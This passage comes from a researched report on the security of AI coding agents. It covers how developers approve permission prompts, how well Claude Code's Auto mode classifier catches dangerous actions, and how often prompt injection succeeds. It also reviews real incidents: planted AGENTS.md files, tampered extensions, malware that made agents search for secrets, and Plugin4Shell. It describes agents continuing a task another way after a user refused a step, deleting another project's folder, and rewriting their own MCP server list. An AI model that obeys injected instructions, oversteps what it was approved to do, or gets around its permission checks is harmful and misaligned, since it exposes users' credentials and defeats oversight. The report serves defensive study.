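Accurate prompts also fail if people approve them without reading. Zhong and colleagues sort the 105 reports in which the user's approval played a part into two overlapping groups. In 80, the product had approved the action automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

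*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they evidently do push back when asked about the work itself. Many have also stopped seeing the prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and nearly half of active terminal users had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run.

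Developers describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

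In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, answered these questions before testing a new permission system. Sixteen people are too few to establish a rate. Both studies also rely on self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that their respondents understated how careless they had become.

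In the survey, about three quarters of developers look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% are more willing to allow read-only access. This is a sensible guard against accidents but a poorer one against theft, because an agent has to read a key before it can leak it.

Refusing a request does not always stop an agent from continuing the task either. One developer who had refused several requests in Codex told Salerno and colleagues that the agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. It may have, since agents routinely look for an alternative when a person blocks a step.

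### What people approve in experiments

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve it. Their attention declined over time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

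The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less cautious than they would have been on an employer's computer. Anthropic also published the figure to justify a change in its product. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the conditions were equally artificial throughout.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreaching, meaning they went beyond anything the participant had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

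| Method | Participants | Overreaching prompts approved |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 34 | 40.3% |
| A model decides what to pass to the participant | 44 | 46.1% |
| The participant sets rules in advance | 35 | 66.8% |

In the second group, the model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Nearly half of the overreaching actions still went ahead because participants approved them.

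Participants in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant made a request, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests that reached them. Some had said before the simulation that the assistant should never do a particular thing, but they approved 24 of 56 such actions when asked. Even so, participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

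Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited more for the third group alone. Leaving out the late recruits gave a similar result. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The comparison with the model's review was less certain. The study is weaker evidence about developers, who know more about commands but also see far more prompts. The assistant also overstepped on its own, with no attacker choosing requests that would look harmless.

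As a rough estimate, suppose an injected instruction leads an agent to make five overreaching requests, and the user has a 40.3% chance of approving each one, independently of the others. The chance that the user refuses all five is 0.597^5, or about 7.6%, so the chance that at least one is approved is about 92%.

However, the 92% figure assumes that approvals are independent, which is doubtful. Approval in Yan's first group ranged from 20.6% for announcing publicly that the user was traveling to 88.2% for calling the airport to confirm a flight, so the odds depend on what the agent asks. They also depend on the user. If 40.3% of users approved everything and the rest refused everything, the average would be the same, but the chance that at least one of five requests passes would be only 40.3%. Refusing one request might also make a user more suspicious of the next, whereas fatigue would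 have the opposite effect. An attacker may also need one particular approval rather than any one of the five. The 92% figure shows how quickly the risk can build up, but it does not predict the outcome of a real attack. Still, 33 of the 35 participants who set rules approved at least one overreaching request.

### Can a better prompt help?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better when the approval prompt contains more information. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the problem lies in an earlier step.

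Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each participant used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
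| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly went with fewer unsafe approvals. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helps more than only listing the same facts. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower when the consequence was stated, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may have been no effect. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

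Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the shortest prompt. Answering a hundred prompts at that pace would take a developer 55 minutes. The statements in the experiment were correct by design, whereas a real product would have to work them out. The researchers' own monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

Li and colleagues instead tried to reduce the number of prompts with a system called ConLeash. It lets a user approve a kind of action within a limit, such as searches inside one folder, and asks again only when the agent goes beyond that limit. Participants granted lasting permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. This suggests that people will give up some prompts if the permission they grant is narrow. The researchers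 tested their own system on only 16 people, so its effect in daily use is still uncertain.

### When a model approves the command

Vendors have mostly chosen instead to let a model decide which actions are safe, and it matters which model decides. On Antigravity's Auto setting, the model that had just read an injected instruction also decided whether the resulting command was safe. Claude Code's Auto mode uses a separate classifier. This mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

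According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review, while shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable, or the files and web pages the agent has read, so injected text cannot reach it directly. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews what was flagged.

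When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is available, the program stops. A separate check scans what the agent reads for signs of injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

The exemption for edits inside the project still applied in Claude Code 2.1.288, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents. Anthropic reasons that developers can review such edits through version control, but edits to the project files that Marzouk and Pillar Security exploited can take effect before anyone reviews them. Claude Code's list of protected paths covers some of these files, and the classifier does not examine edits to the rest.

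A sandbox enforces a fixed limit, but the classifier has to predict whether an action is dangerous and whether the user wanted it, and it is sometimes wrong.

Anthropic measured these errors when it introduced the mode. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

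Later tests gave similar figures. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Testers approved 800 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, and rejected six that it would have allowed.

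Auto mode's classifier is probably an improvement for the average user, who approves nearly everything. Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Most of this evidence comes from the vendor or its partners. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in Auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

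In an outside test, Li and colleagues collected 50 work sessions from six developers at two companies and marked 291 moments when the agent went beyond what the user had approved. When they replayed the sessions, Auto mode blocked six of these actions. In one session, it let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another, treating the deletion as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues do not consider this a malfunction, because Auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous in itself and does not track the limits of earlier approvals. Many of the 291 actions may have done no harm, but a user who expects Auto mode to enforce those limits would be mistaken.

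### How often injected text still succeeds

The agent's own model may refuse to follow injected text before any classifier comes into play. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu et al., September 2025) introduced a test system called AIShellJack and reported the attack success rates of 41% to 84%. It tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 on five real codebases, with models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assistants sometimes refused suspicious commands, but neither product and none of the models resisted attacks reliably. Blocking terminal access did not remove the risk, because the agent could still put harmful code into the project for the developer to run later.

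Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues reported a more controlled test in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (August 2026). They used one model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, in the open-source agent OpenCode, with no approval prompts. In 1,261 sessions on 100 public projects, they asked the agent to explain what the project did and how its code was organized. The README contained an instruction to run a script, which only printed a marker to prove it had run.

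The attack succeeded in 44.0% of sessions on loosely organized projects, 34.4% on those in the middle and 26.5% on the most modular ones, whose code is divided into well-separated parts. Each rate combines the share of sessions in which the agent opened the README and the share of those in which it obeyed the instruction there. On loosely organized projects, the agent opened the README in 92.1% of sessions and obeyed in 47.6% of those. On the most modular projects, it opened the README in 86.0% of sessions but obeyed in only 30.6% of those. The agent usually found the hostile text, so the outcome depended mainly on how the model responded to it.

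On a subset of ten projects, the researchers added an instruction file that told the agent not to run scripts mentioned in the project's files. The attack's success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%, so about one session in ten still ran the script despite an explicit rule. A developer who opens a stranger's project would also have to supply the warning some other way, because the stranger writes the instruction file.

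The newest models in these tests did far better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each in the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as leaked data, fraud or stolen login details.

| Test | Product and model | Conditions | Successful attacks |
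|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, several models | Hostile coding-rules file | 41% to 84% |
| Day and colleagues, 2026 | OpenCode, gpt-oss-120b | Hostile README, no approvals | 26.5% to 44.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |
| Trajectory Labs, 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | A model reviews actions | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, 2026 | Claude Code, Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
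| Trajectory Labs, 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |

The results in the table are not a direct measure of progress, because the attacks, tasks and products differ. AIShellJack placed its text in a rules file, which the product presents to the model as guidance, so the model was probably more likely to follow it. The Trajectory Labs scenarios gave the agent browser tools. Still, the models of 2026 differ greatly. Some resist nearly every attack in a demanding test, while a developer who runs a weaker model without approvals may be about as exposed as users were in 2025.

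The Claude results should also be read with caution. Anthropic paid for the test, although it did not see the scenarios beforehand. The attackers developed their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones, which a determined attacker would do. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly after the test, so its result could now be different. By a common statistical rule, zero successes in 720 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, the limit for a new kind of scenario is closer to 4%.

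Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can reach many people at once. If 10,000 developers opened a hostile project and the attack worked 0.09% of the time, nine of them would be affected on average. At 5.83%, the average would be 583. This calculation assumes that rates from a laboratory test apply to the attack in question, but it does not require the developers' outcomes to be independent.

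## Have attackers used these weaknesses?

Criminals have attacked developers through their coding tools, though mostly by simpler routes than those researchers found in the first days after launch. Public reports mix three grades of evidence:

- a demonstration, in which researchers show that an attack works without harming anyone;
- malicious material in circulation, which someone has found outside a laboratory, without proof that its users lost anything;
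- a confirmed loss, in which attackers took data, money or access from real victims.

If an attacker tampered with a vendor's release but nobody who installed it is known to have lost anything, the case counts as circulation.

Almost all the flaws described so far come from demonstrations, including GhostApproval, in which approval prompts named the wrong file. Some demonstrations take place on real company networks. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes how researchers used a beacon, code that reports back when it runs, to trace installations of unknown packages to coding agents, including Claude and Codex. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents accept vendors' documentation as true and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

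### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Websites can save files to that folder without the user's approval. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it directed OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the installation, so this attack was in circulation but did not succeed. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, nobody knows how the file got there.

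In Forever's tests of the file, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts when the researchers opened it in the Downloads folder and gave it any task. Most tests replaced the attacker's code with a harmless program that only opened a calculator. Claude Code was much harder to deceive, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. Claude Code followed that file in about 50% of attempts, which exposed the user's login token and let the researchers take over the account.

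The two rates can't be used to rank the products, because the files and their goals differed. Both are far above the rates Trajectory Labs measured in July, probably in part because the text was in an instruction file. Help Net Security reports the percentages without the number of attempts.

Forever thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed. About half of Forever's customers start agents in the Downloads folder, and it advises developers never to do this.

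Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal has received many more such files. Skill files teach an agent how to do a task, and *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) reports a steady increase since the start of 2026 in those with risky or malicious instructions. One instructed the agent to send out API keys without telling the user, and had gone undetected for nearly two months. Not every sample was harmful, and a file's submission to VirusTotal does not show that it reached a victim.

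### Tampered releases

In July 2025, someone added hostile code to the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code, which had nearly one million installs according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software that other people install. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token with too much access let the attacker change the extension's source code, and that the next release, version 1.84.0, included the change. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the code was meant to make Amazon's agent wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

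AWS found no changes to customers' systems because a syntax error kept the attacker's code from running. The incident therefore does not show whether the model would have refused.

In December 2025, the company behind Cline, another coding agent, set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub and let it run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and so give Claude instructions. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains how an attacker could then have stolen Cline's publishing credentials. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, but the company did not act until he published it on February 9. It then removed the bug-sorting workflow within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

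On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's terminal program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. Rescana, citing the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads, some of which may have come from automated systems. OSV's advisory *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low, and Cline found no theft of user data. The low rating reflects what the attacker chose to install, and the same access could have delivered malware.

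A family of worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, has also reached coding tools. On April 29, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of four packages from the software company SAP. According to *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP*, they also used a coding assistant's GitHub access to commit malicious code to a corporate repository.

On June 5, a variant named Miasma reached Microsoft. An attacker used a contributor's account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public projects. Opening the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code would start a program that collected credentials. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. There is no count of victims, so this case too shows only that the malware was circulating.

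NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* says that earlier versions of the worm ran when a developer installed a package, but this one ran when a developer opened a project. It names a group called TeamPCP as the operator. Zscaler ThreatLabz (2026) is less certain who was behind the activity after May 12, when the worm's complete source code became public.

### Fake job interviews

Contagious Interview, the longest-running campaign with confirmed losses, does not need an AI feature. Microsoft (2026) describes it as active since at least December 2022, with attackers posing as recruiters from cryptocurrency or AI companies and giving developers a programming assignment. In recent intrusions, the victim opens the assignment in VS Code and agrees to trust its author, and the editor then runs an automatic task that installs a backdoor. In Cursor, the same feature ran tasks without asking the user.

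Microsoft saw such intrusions at its customers, including enterprise software providers and media firms. The attackers searched for password stores, cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and sent what they found to their own servers. Microsoft does not say how many victims there were. Trend Micro, which calls the group Void Dokkaebi, identified more than 750 infected repositories and over 500 malicious VS Code task configurations in March 2026. Developers who work on a victim's projects can be infected in turn.

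That same month, someone submitted a task file to VirusTotal from a folder labeled as a coding challenge, in a subfolder named after Cursor. No security engine flagged the file for several days. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found strong similarities to campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea.

### Malware that asked the agent for help

The attack on Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million weekly installs, produced the best data on how coding agents behave when a real attacker uses them. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx maintainers, reports that attackers stole a publishing token and, on August 26, 2025, released malicious versions that stayed available for four hours. The malware collected access tokens and other secrets and published them in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts.

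Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. Attackers then used stolen tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. INCIBE lists the compromise as CVE-2025-10894, with a severity score of 9.6.

The malware also looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line tools. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that the malware started them with their approval prompts switched off and had them search for sensitive files. The attackers did not need a flaw in these agents, because a program running with the developer's permissions can start them.

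Two of the five trust assumptions partly held. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, though Gemini refused less often. Gemini CLI's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. About half of the victims had one of the tools installed, and the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Ordinary code did most of the damage, since Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware took, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak.

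### The extension in Cursor's marketplace

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says that at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without any action from the user. It added a key for remote login and sent the attacker information about the computer, including the names of settings that looked like credentials, but not their values.

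Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that these steps worked, but that remote login failed on many machines because the code had errors and needed administrator rights. The confirmed loss is therefore limited to information about the machines. It is not known whether the attacker logged in to any of the remaining machines.

The security firm Phorion reported finding the poisoned copy of the Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a public extension store that editors such as Cursor rely on. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes this and says it appeared only in Cursor's own marketplace. He points out in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) that users could not have spotted an impostor, because this was the official listing. The News International's *Malicious Claude Code extension hit Cursor* reports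 that a fake extension from Open VSX cost one developer $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025.

### Hijacked sessions and stolen tokens

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarizes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active coding-assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. After the installation, the attacker stole GitHub tokens and source code, then released a worm that spread through about 100 internal repositories. Of the confirmed losses, this one most resembles the researchers' demonstrations, because the attacker worked through the agent's suggestions. Trent's account is second-hand and does not explain how the attacker took over the session.

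Attackers also steal the tokens that developers use to access AI tools. In November 2026, a campaign named wfx-loot pushed malware to tens of thousands of GitHub repositories. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the malware ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent secrets to the attacker. The malware collected cloud credentials and tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot.

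### What the attackers relied on

| Case | Date | How the attackers got in | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | Token with too much access | Circulation |
| Nx packages | August 2025 | Stolen publishing token | Confirmed loss |
| Cline | February 2026 | Exposed publishing token, probably through prompt injection | Circulation |
| Contagious Interview | Microsoft's account, March 2026 | Fake job task and a trusted folder | Confirmed loss |
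| SAP packages | April 2026 | Tampered packages | Circulation |
| Miasma at Microsoft | June 2026 | Contributor's account | Circulation |
| Software provider | September 2026 | Hijacked assistant session | Confirmed loss |
| File in Downloads | October 2026 | Unknown | Circulation |
| Claude Code extension | October 2026 | Tampered listing in Cursor's marketplace | Confirmed loss |
| wfx-loot | November 2026 | Stolen GitHub credentials | Confirmed loss |

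In most of these cases the attackers already had a credential or persuaded a person to open something. The coding tool then gave them a way to run code or find secrets. Attackers most often exploited the assumption that a project, package or extension is safe, and they seldom needed to defeat an approval check or a sandbox.

### The launch-week flaws

No public report describes criminals using Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, Mindgard's attack on Antigravity or any of Rehberger's five Antigravity findings. Attackers may have had little reason to use them, because Google fixed the Gemini CLI flaw a month after launch, Antigravity was new, and fake interviews and poisoned packages already worked.

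The lack of reports is still weak evidence, because a victim might never find out. Gemini CLI kept sparse logs, so a stolen token would have left little trace on the machine. In the wfx-loot campaign, the attacker deleted the records of each run within about a minute, and Help Net Security warns that failing to find the campaign's usual traces proves little. Although the Nx theft put the stolen data on public pages, the vast majority of the more than 50 large organizations that Wiz contacted had not known that the attack affected them.

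What we can conclude from the lack of reported thefts depends on how likely victims are to notice and report one. If each victim had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of no reports would be 36% with 20 victims (0.95^20) and almost zero with 200. At a reporting rate of 0.5%, it would be about 37% even with 200 victims. Nobody has measured the real rate for these tools. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against large-scale use of the launch-week flaws, but only weak evidence against a few targeted thefts.

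## Are tools less secure at launch than later?

In 2026, researchers kept finding serious flaws in tools that had been on the market for months or years, so developers may not avoid most of the danger by waiting a few weeks to adopt a new tool. Google fixed the Gemini CLI flaw a month after launch, and the early reports seem to suggest that tools become safer with age, but researchers also test new products hardest.

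### From launch to the first report

Public sources confirm the relevant dates for five coding tools. The table shows the number of days from launch to the earliest dated report of a serious flaw, and from that report to the fix.

| Product | Launch | Report to the vendor | Days between | Days to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | June 25, 2025 | June 27, 2025 | 2 | 28 |
| Kiro | July 14, 2025 | July 15, 2025 | 1 | 17 |
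| Antigravity | November 18, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | 1 | No confirmed date |
| Cortex Code CLI | February 2, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 3 | 23 |
| Copilot CLI | February 25, 2026 | February 25, 2026 | 0 | No fix announced |

Kiro's launch date comes from SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025); Rehberger gives July 15 as the release day. Using tests he had already prepared for other coding agents, Rehberger found that Kiro's agent could change its own settings. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) dates the fix to August 1. The fix made Kiro ask for confirmation in Supervised mode, but the bulletin mentions no such change to Autopilot, where the agent works with fewer interruptions.

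The flaw in Cortex Code, Snowflake's command-line agent, combined two mistakes. The program was supposed to check every part of a command against a list of safe commands, but it skipped one kind of part. It also let the agent request that a command run outside the sandbox, and relied on the same check to involve the user. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* reports that the attack worked about half the time. In one run, the main agent warned the user not to run a malicious command that one of its helper agents had already run.

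For Copilot CLI, the result depends on which release counts as the launch. GitHub (2025) opened a public preview on September 25, 2025, and GitHub (2026) announced the general release 153 days later. On the day of the general release, PromptArmor reported that an outsider's program could run without the user's approval (*GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*). GitHub replied that it already knew about the issue, so the report date doesn't show when the weakness appeared.

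IBM's Bob would have a negative gap between full release and first published flaw, because PromptArmor published a flaw in it before the full release. TechRadar's *IBM's AI 'Bob' could be manipulated to download and execute malware* quotes PromptArmor as saying it did so to warn people already using the beta version. The attack worked only if the user had allowed at least one familiar command to run without asking for approval.

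A flaw can also be older than the product. PromptArmor demonstrated file theft from Claude Cowork, a general office agent, two days after its release, but The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the underlying weakness was known before Cowork existed. Similarly, Rehberger reported five weaknesses in Antigravity that he had already reported in Windsurf six months earlier. In such cases, the short gap between launch and disclosure reflects the reuse of old code or an old design.

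### Why the early reports prove less than they seem to

The table includes only products in which somebody reported a flaw and published the dates, so the five are not a random sample. Nobody keeps a list of launches after which researchers found nothing or did not look.

Suppose researchers found flaws in each product at a constant rate, on average one every 60 days. The chance of finding one within three days of launch would be 1 − e^(−3/60), or about 4.9%. Among 100 launches, about five products would have such an early find by luck. A table of only those five would look much like the one above, even though flaws were found no faster at launch than later.

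Extra attention at launch probably explains the early reports better than luck alone. Google and Amazon launched three of the five tools, and all three had a report within two days, which would be very unlikely by chance at that rate. Rehberger wrote at Embrace The Red that he couldn't resist testing Kiro on its release day. PromptArmor found two of the five flaws and notes that both reports reached the top five on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A flaw in a famous new product attracts more readers than it would a year later, so a security company such as PromptArmor has a commercial reason to test early.

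Nobody has assembled the comparison group needed to show that these tools are less secure at launch than other software. It would need to contain ordinary editors and command-line programs, released by similar companies and tested with similar effort.

These flaws were easy to find, since outsiders needed only a day or two and at least one used existing tests.

### Flaws in established tools

New reports about established tools appeared in most months of 2026, whereas reports should become rarer after launch if launch were the dangerous period. The table gives the month of publication, except for Amazon Q Developer and Claude Code Desktop, where it gives the month of the fix.

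| 2026 | Product | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| April | Gemini CLI | It trusted any folder when it ran without a user |
| April | Antigravity | A file search ran before Secure Mode's checks |
| May | Amazon Q Developer | It started a project's MCP servers without asking |
| July | Six assistants (GhostApproval) | Users had no accurate prompt before an edit outside the project |
| July | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI, Antigravity | Important actions happened outside the sandbox |
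| July | Cursor's terminal program | It ran a project's command before asking about trust |
| August | Claude Code Desktop | Its preview pane ran a hostile script |
| August | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Outsiders could attack agents in automated workflows |
| September | Four agents (Plugin4Shell) | They could install code that nobody had reviewed |
| October | OpenCode | A hostile MCP server could run code during login |
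| October | Five products with built-in browsers | Pages or local files could get around browser rules |

The second August entry comes from research on agents running in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, presented at the Black Hat security conference. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a hostile bug report could make Claude Code run an outsider's code and reveal credentials. Anthropic issued several patches before the flaw received a CVE. Cline's bug-sorting workflow had been vulnerable in the same way.

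Reports of security problems in Kiro continued after the July 2025 report. On December 11, Mindgard reported a possible data leak involving a feature called Powers (*Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*). In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) disclosed that opening a project with specially named folders could run commands. In March, AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) described another flaw that a hostile project could exploit as soon as the user opened it. In May, AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) described a way to run tools in Kiro's command-line version without approval.

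The sixth report closely resembled the first. In February 2026, Nicole Fishbein of Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security told AWS that Kiro's agent could still rewrite a list of MCP servers. The vulnerable settings in 2025 had been in the project, but this list was in the user's private folder, and Kiro did not protect it as it did other sensitive files. Sometimes a pop-up asked the user to approve the change, but Kiro loaded the new list regardless of the answer. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded within one or two attempts and that AWS had fixed the flaw by April 3.

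Five of the six reports about Kiro came almost five months or more after launch. These later reports do not show that Kiro became less secure, since AWS added features and more people had time to examine the product. But a developer who waited a month after launch before using Kiro would have avoided only one of the six.

CVE records would distort this history. The Cortex Code flaw dates from the product's first week, but its record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), appeared on April 16, so a count by CVE date would place the flaw in the third month. Neither Kiro settings flaw has a CVE, and Snyk lists none for the Gemini CLI flaw.

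Vulnerability counts can also miss flaws in established tools. Pillar Security reported the OpenCode flaw at the end of August 2026 and rated it 9.8 out of 10. OpenCode's developer fixed it on September 28 without a CVE or an advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). If Pillar had not published its own account on October 19, the flaw might never have been counted.

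### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell is the clearest evidence that older products are also at risk, because it affected four leading agents at once and defeated a safeguard. Plugins add abilities to an agent, and users install them from online marketplaces. Attackers had already poisoned such marketplaces, and Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the industry responded by locking each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. This lock, known as pinning, uses a 40-character identifier for one exact snapshot of the code. A reviewer checks the snapshot, the marketplace records its identifier, and the agent should install only that snapshot.

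On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's recorded snapshot but never checked that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the lock still appeared intact. That code would run with the permissions of the person using the agent.

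Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so users did not have to click anything. When a marketplace approved a new version, the agent repeated the flawed installation step, so the attack could also reach people who had installed the plugin long before. Companies that followed the recommended practice of reviewing and pinning every plugin were also exposed.

An attacker could gain the necessary control by publishing a useful plugin and changing it after review, or by taking over the repository of someone else's plugin. AIR had studied both methods. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), a skill AIR built had spread to more than 26,000 agents, and AIR had identified 925 hijacked skills in active use, which reached 134,000 agents.

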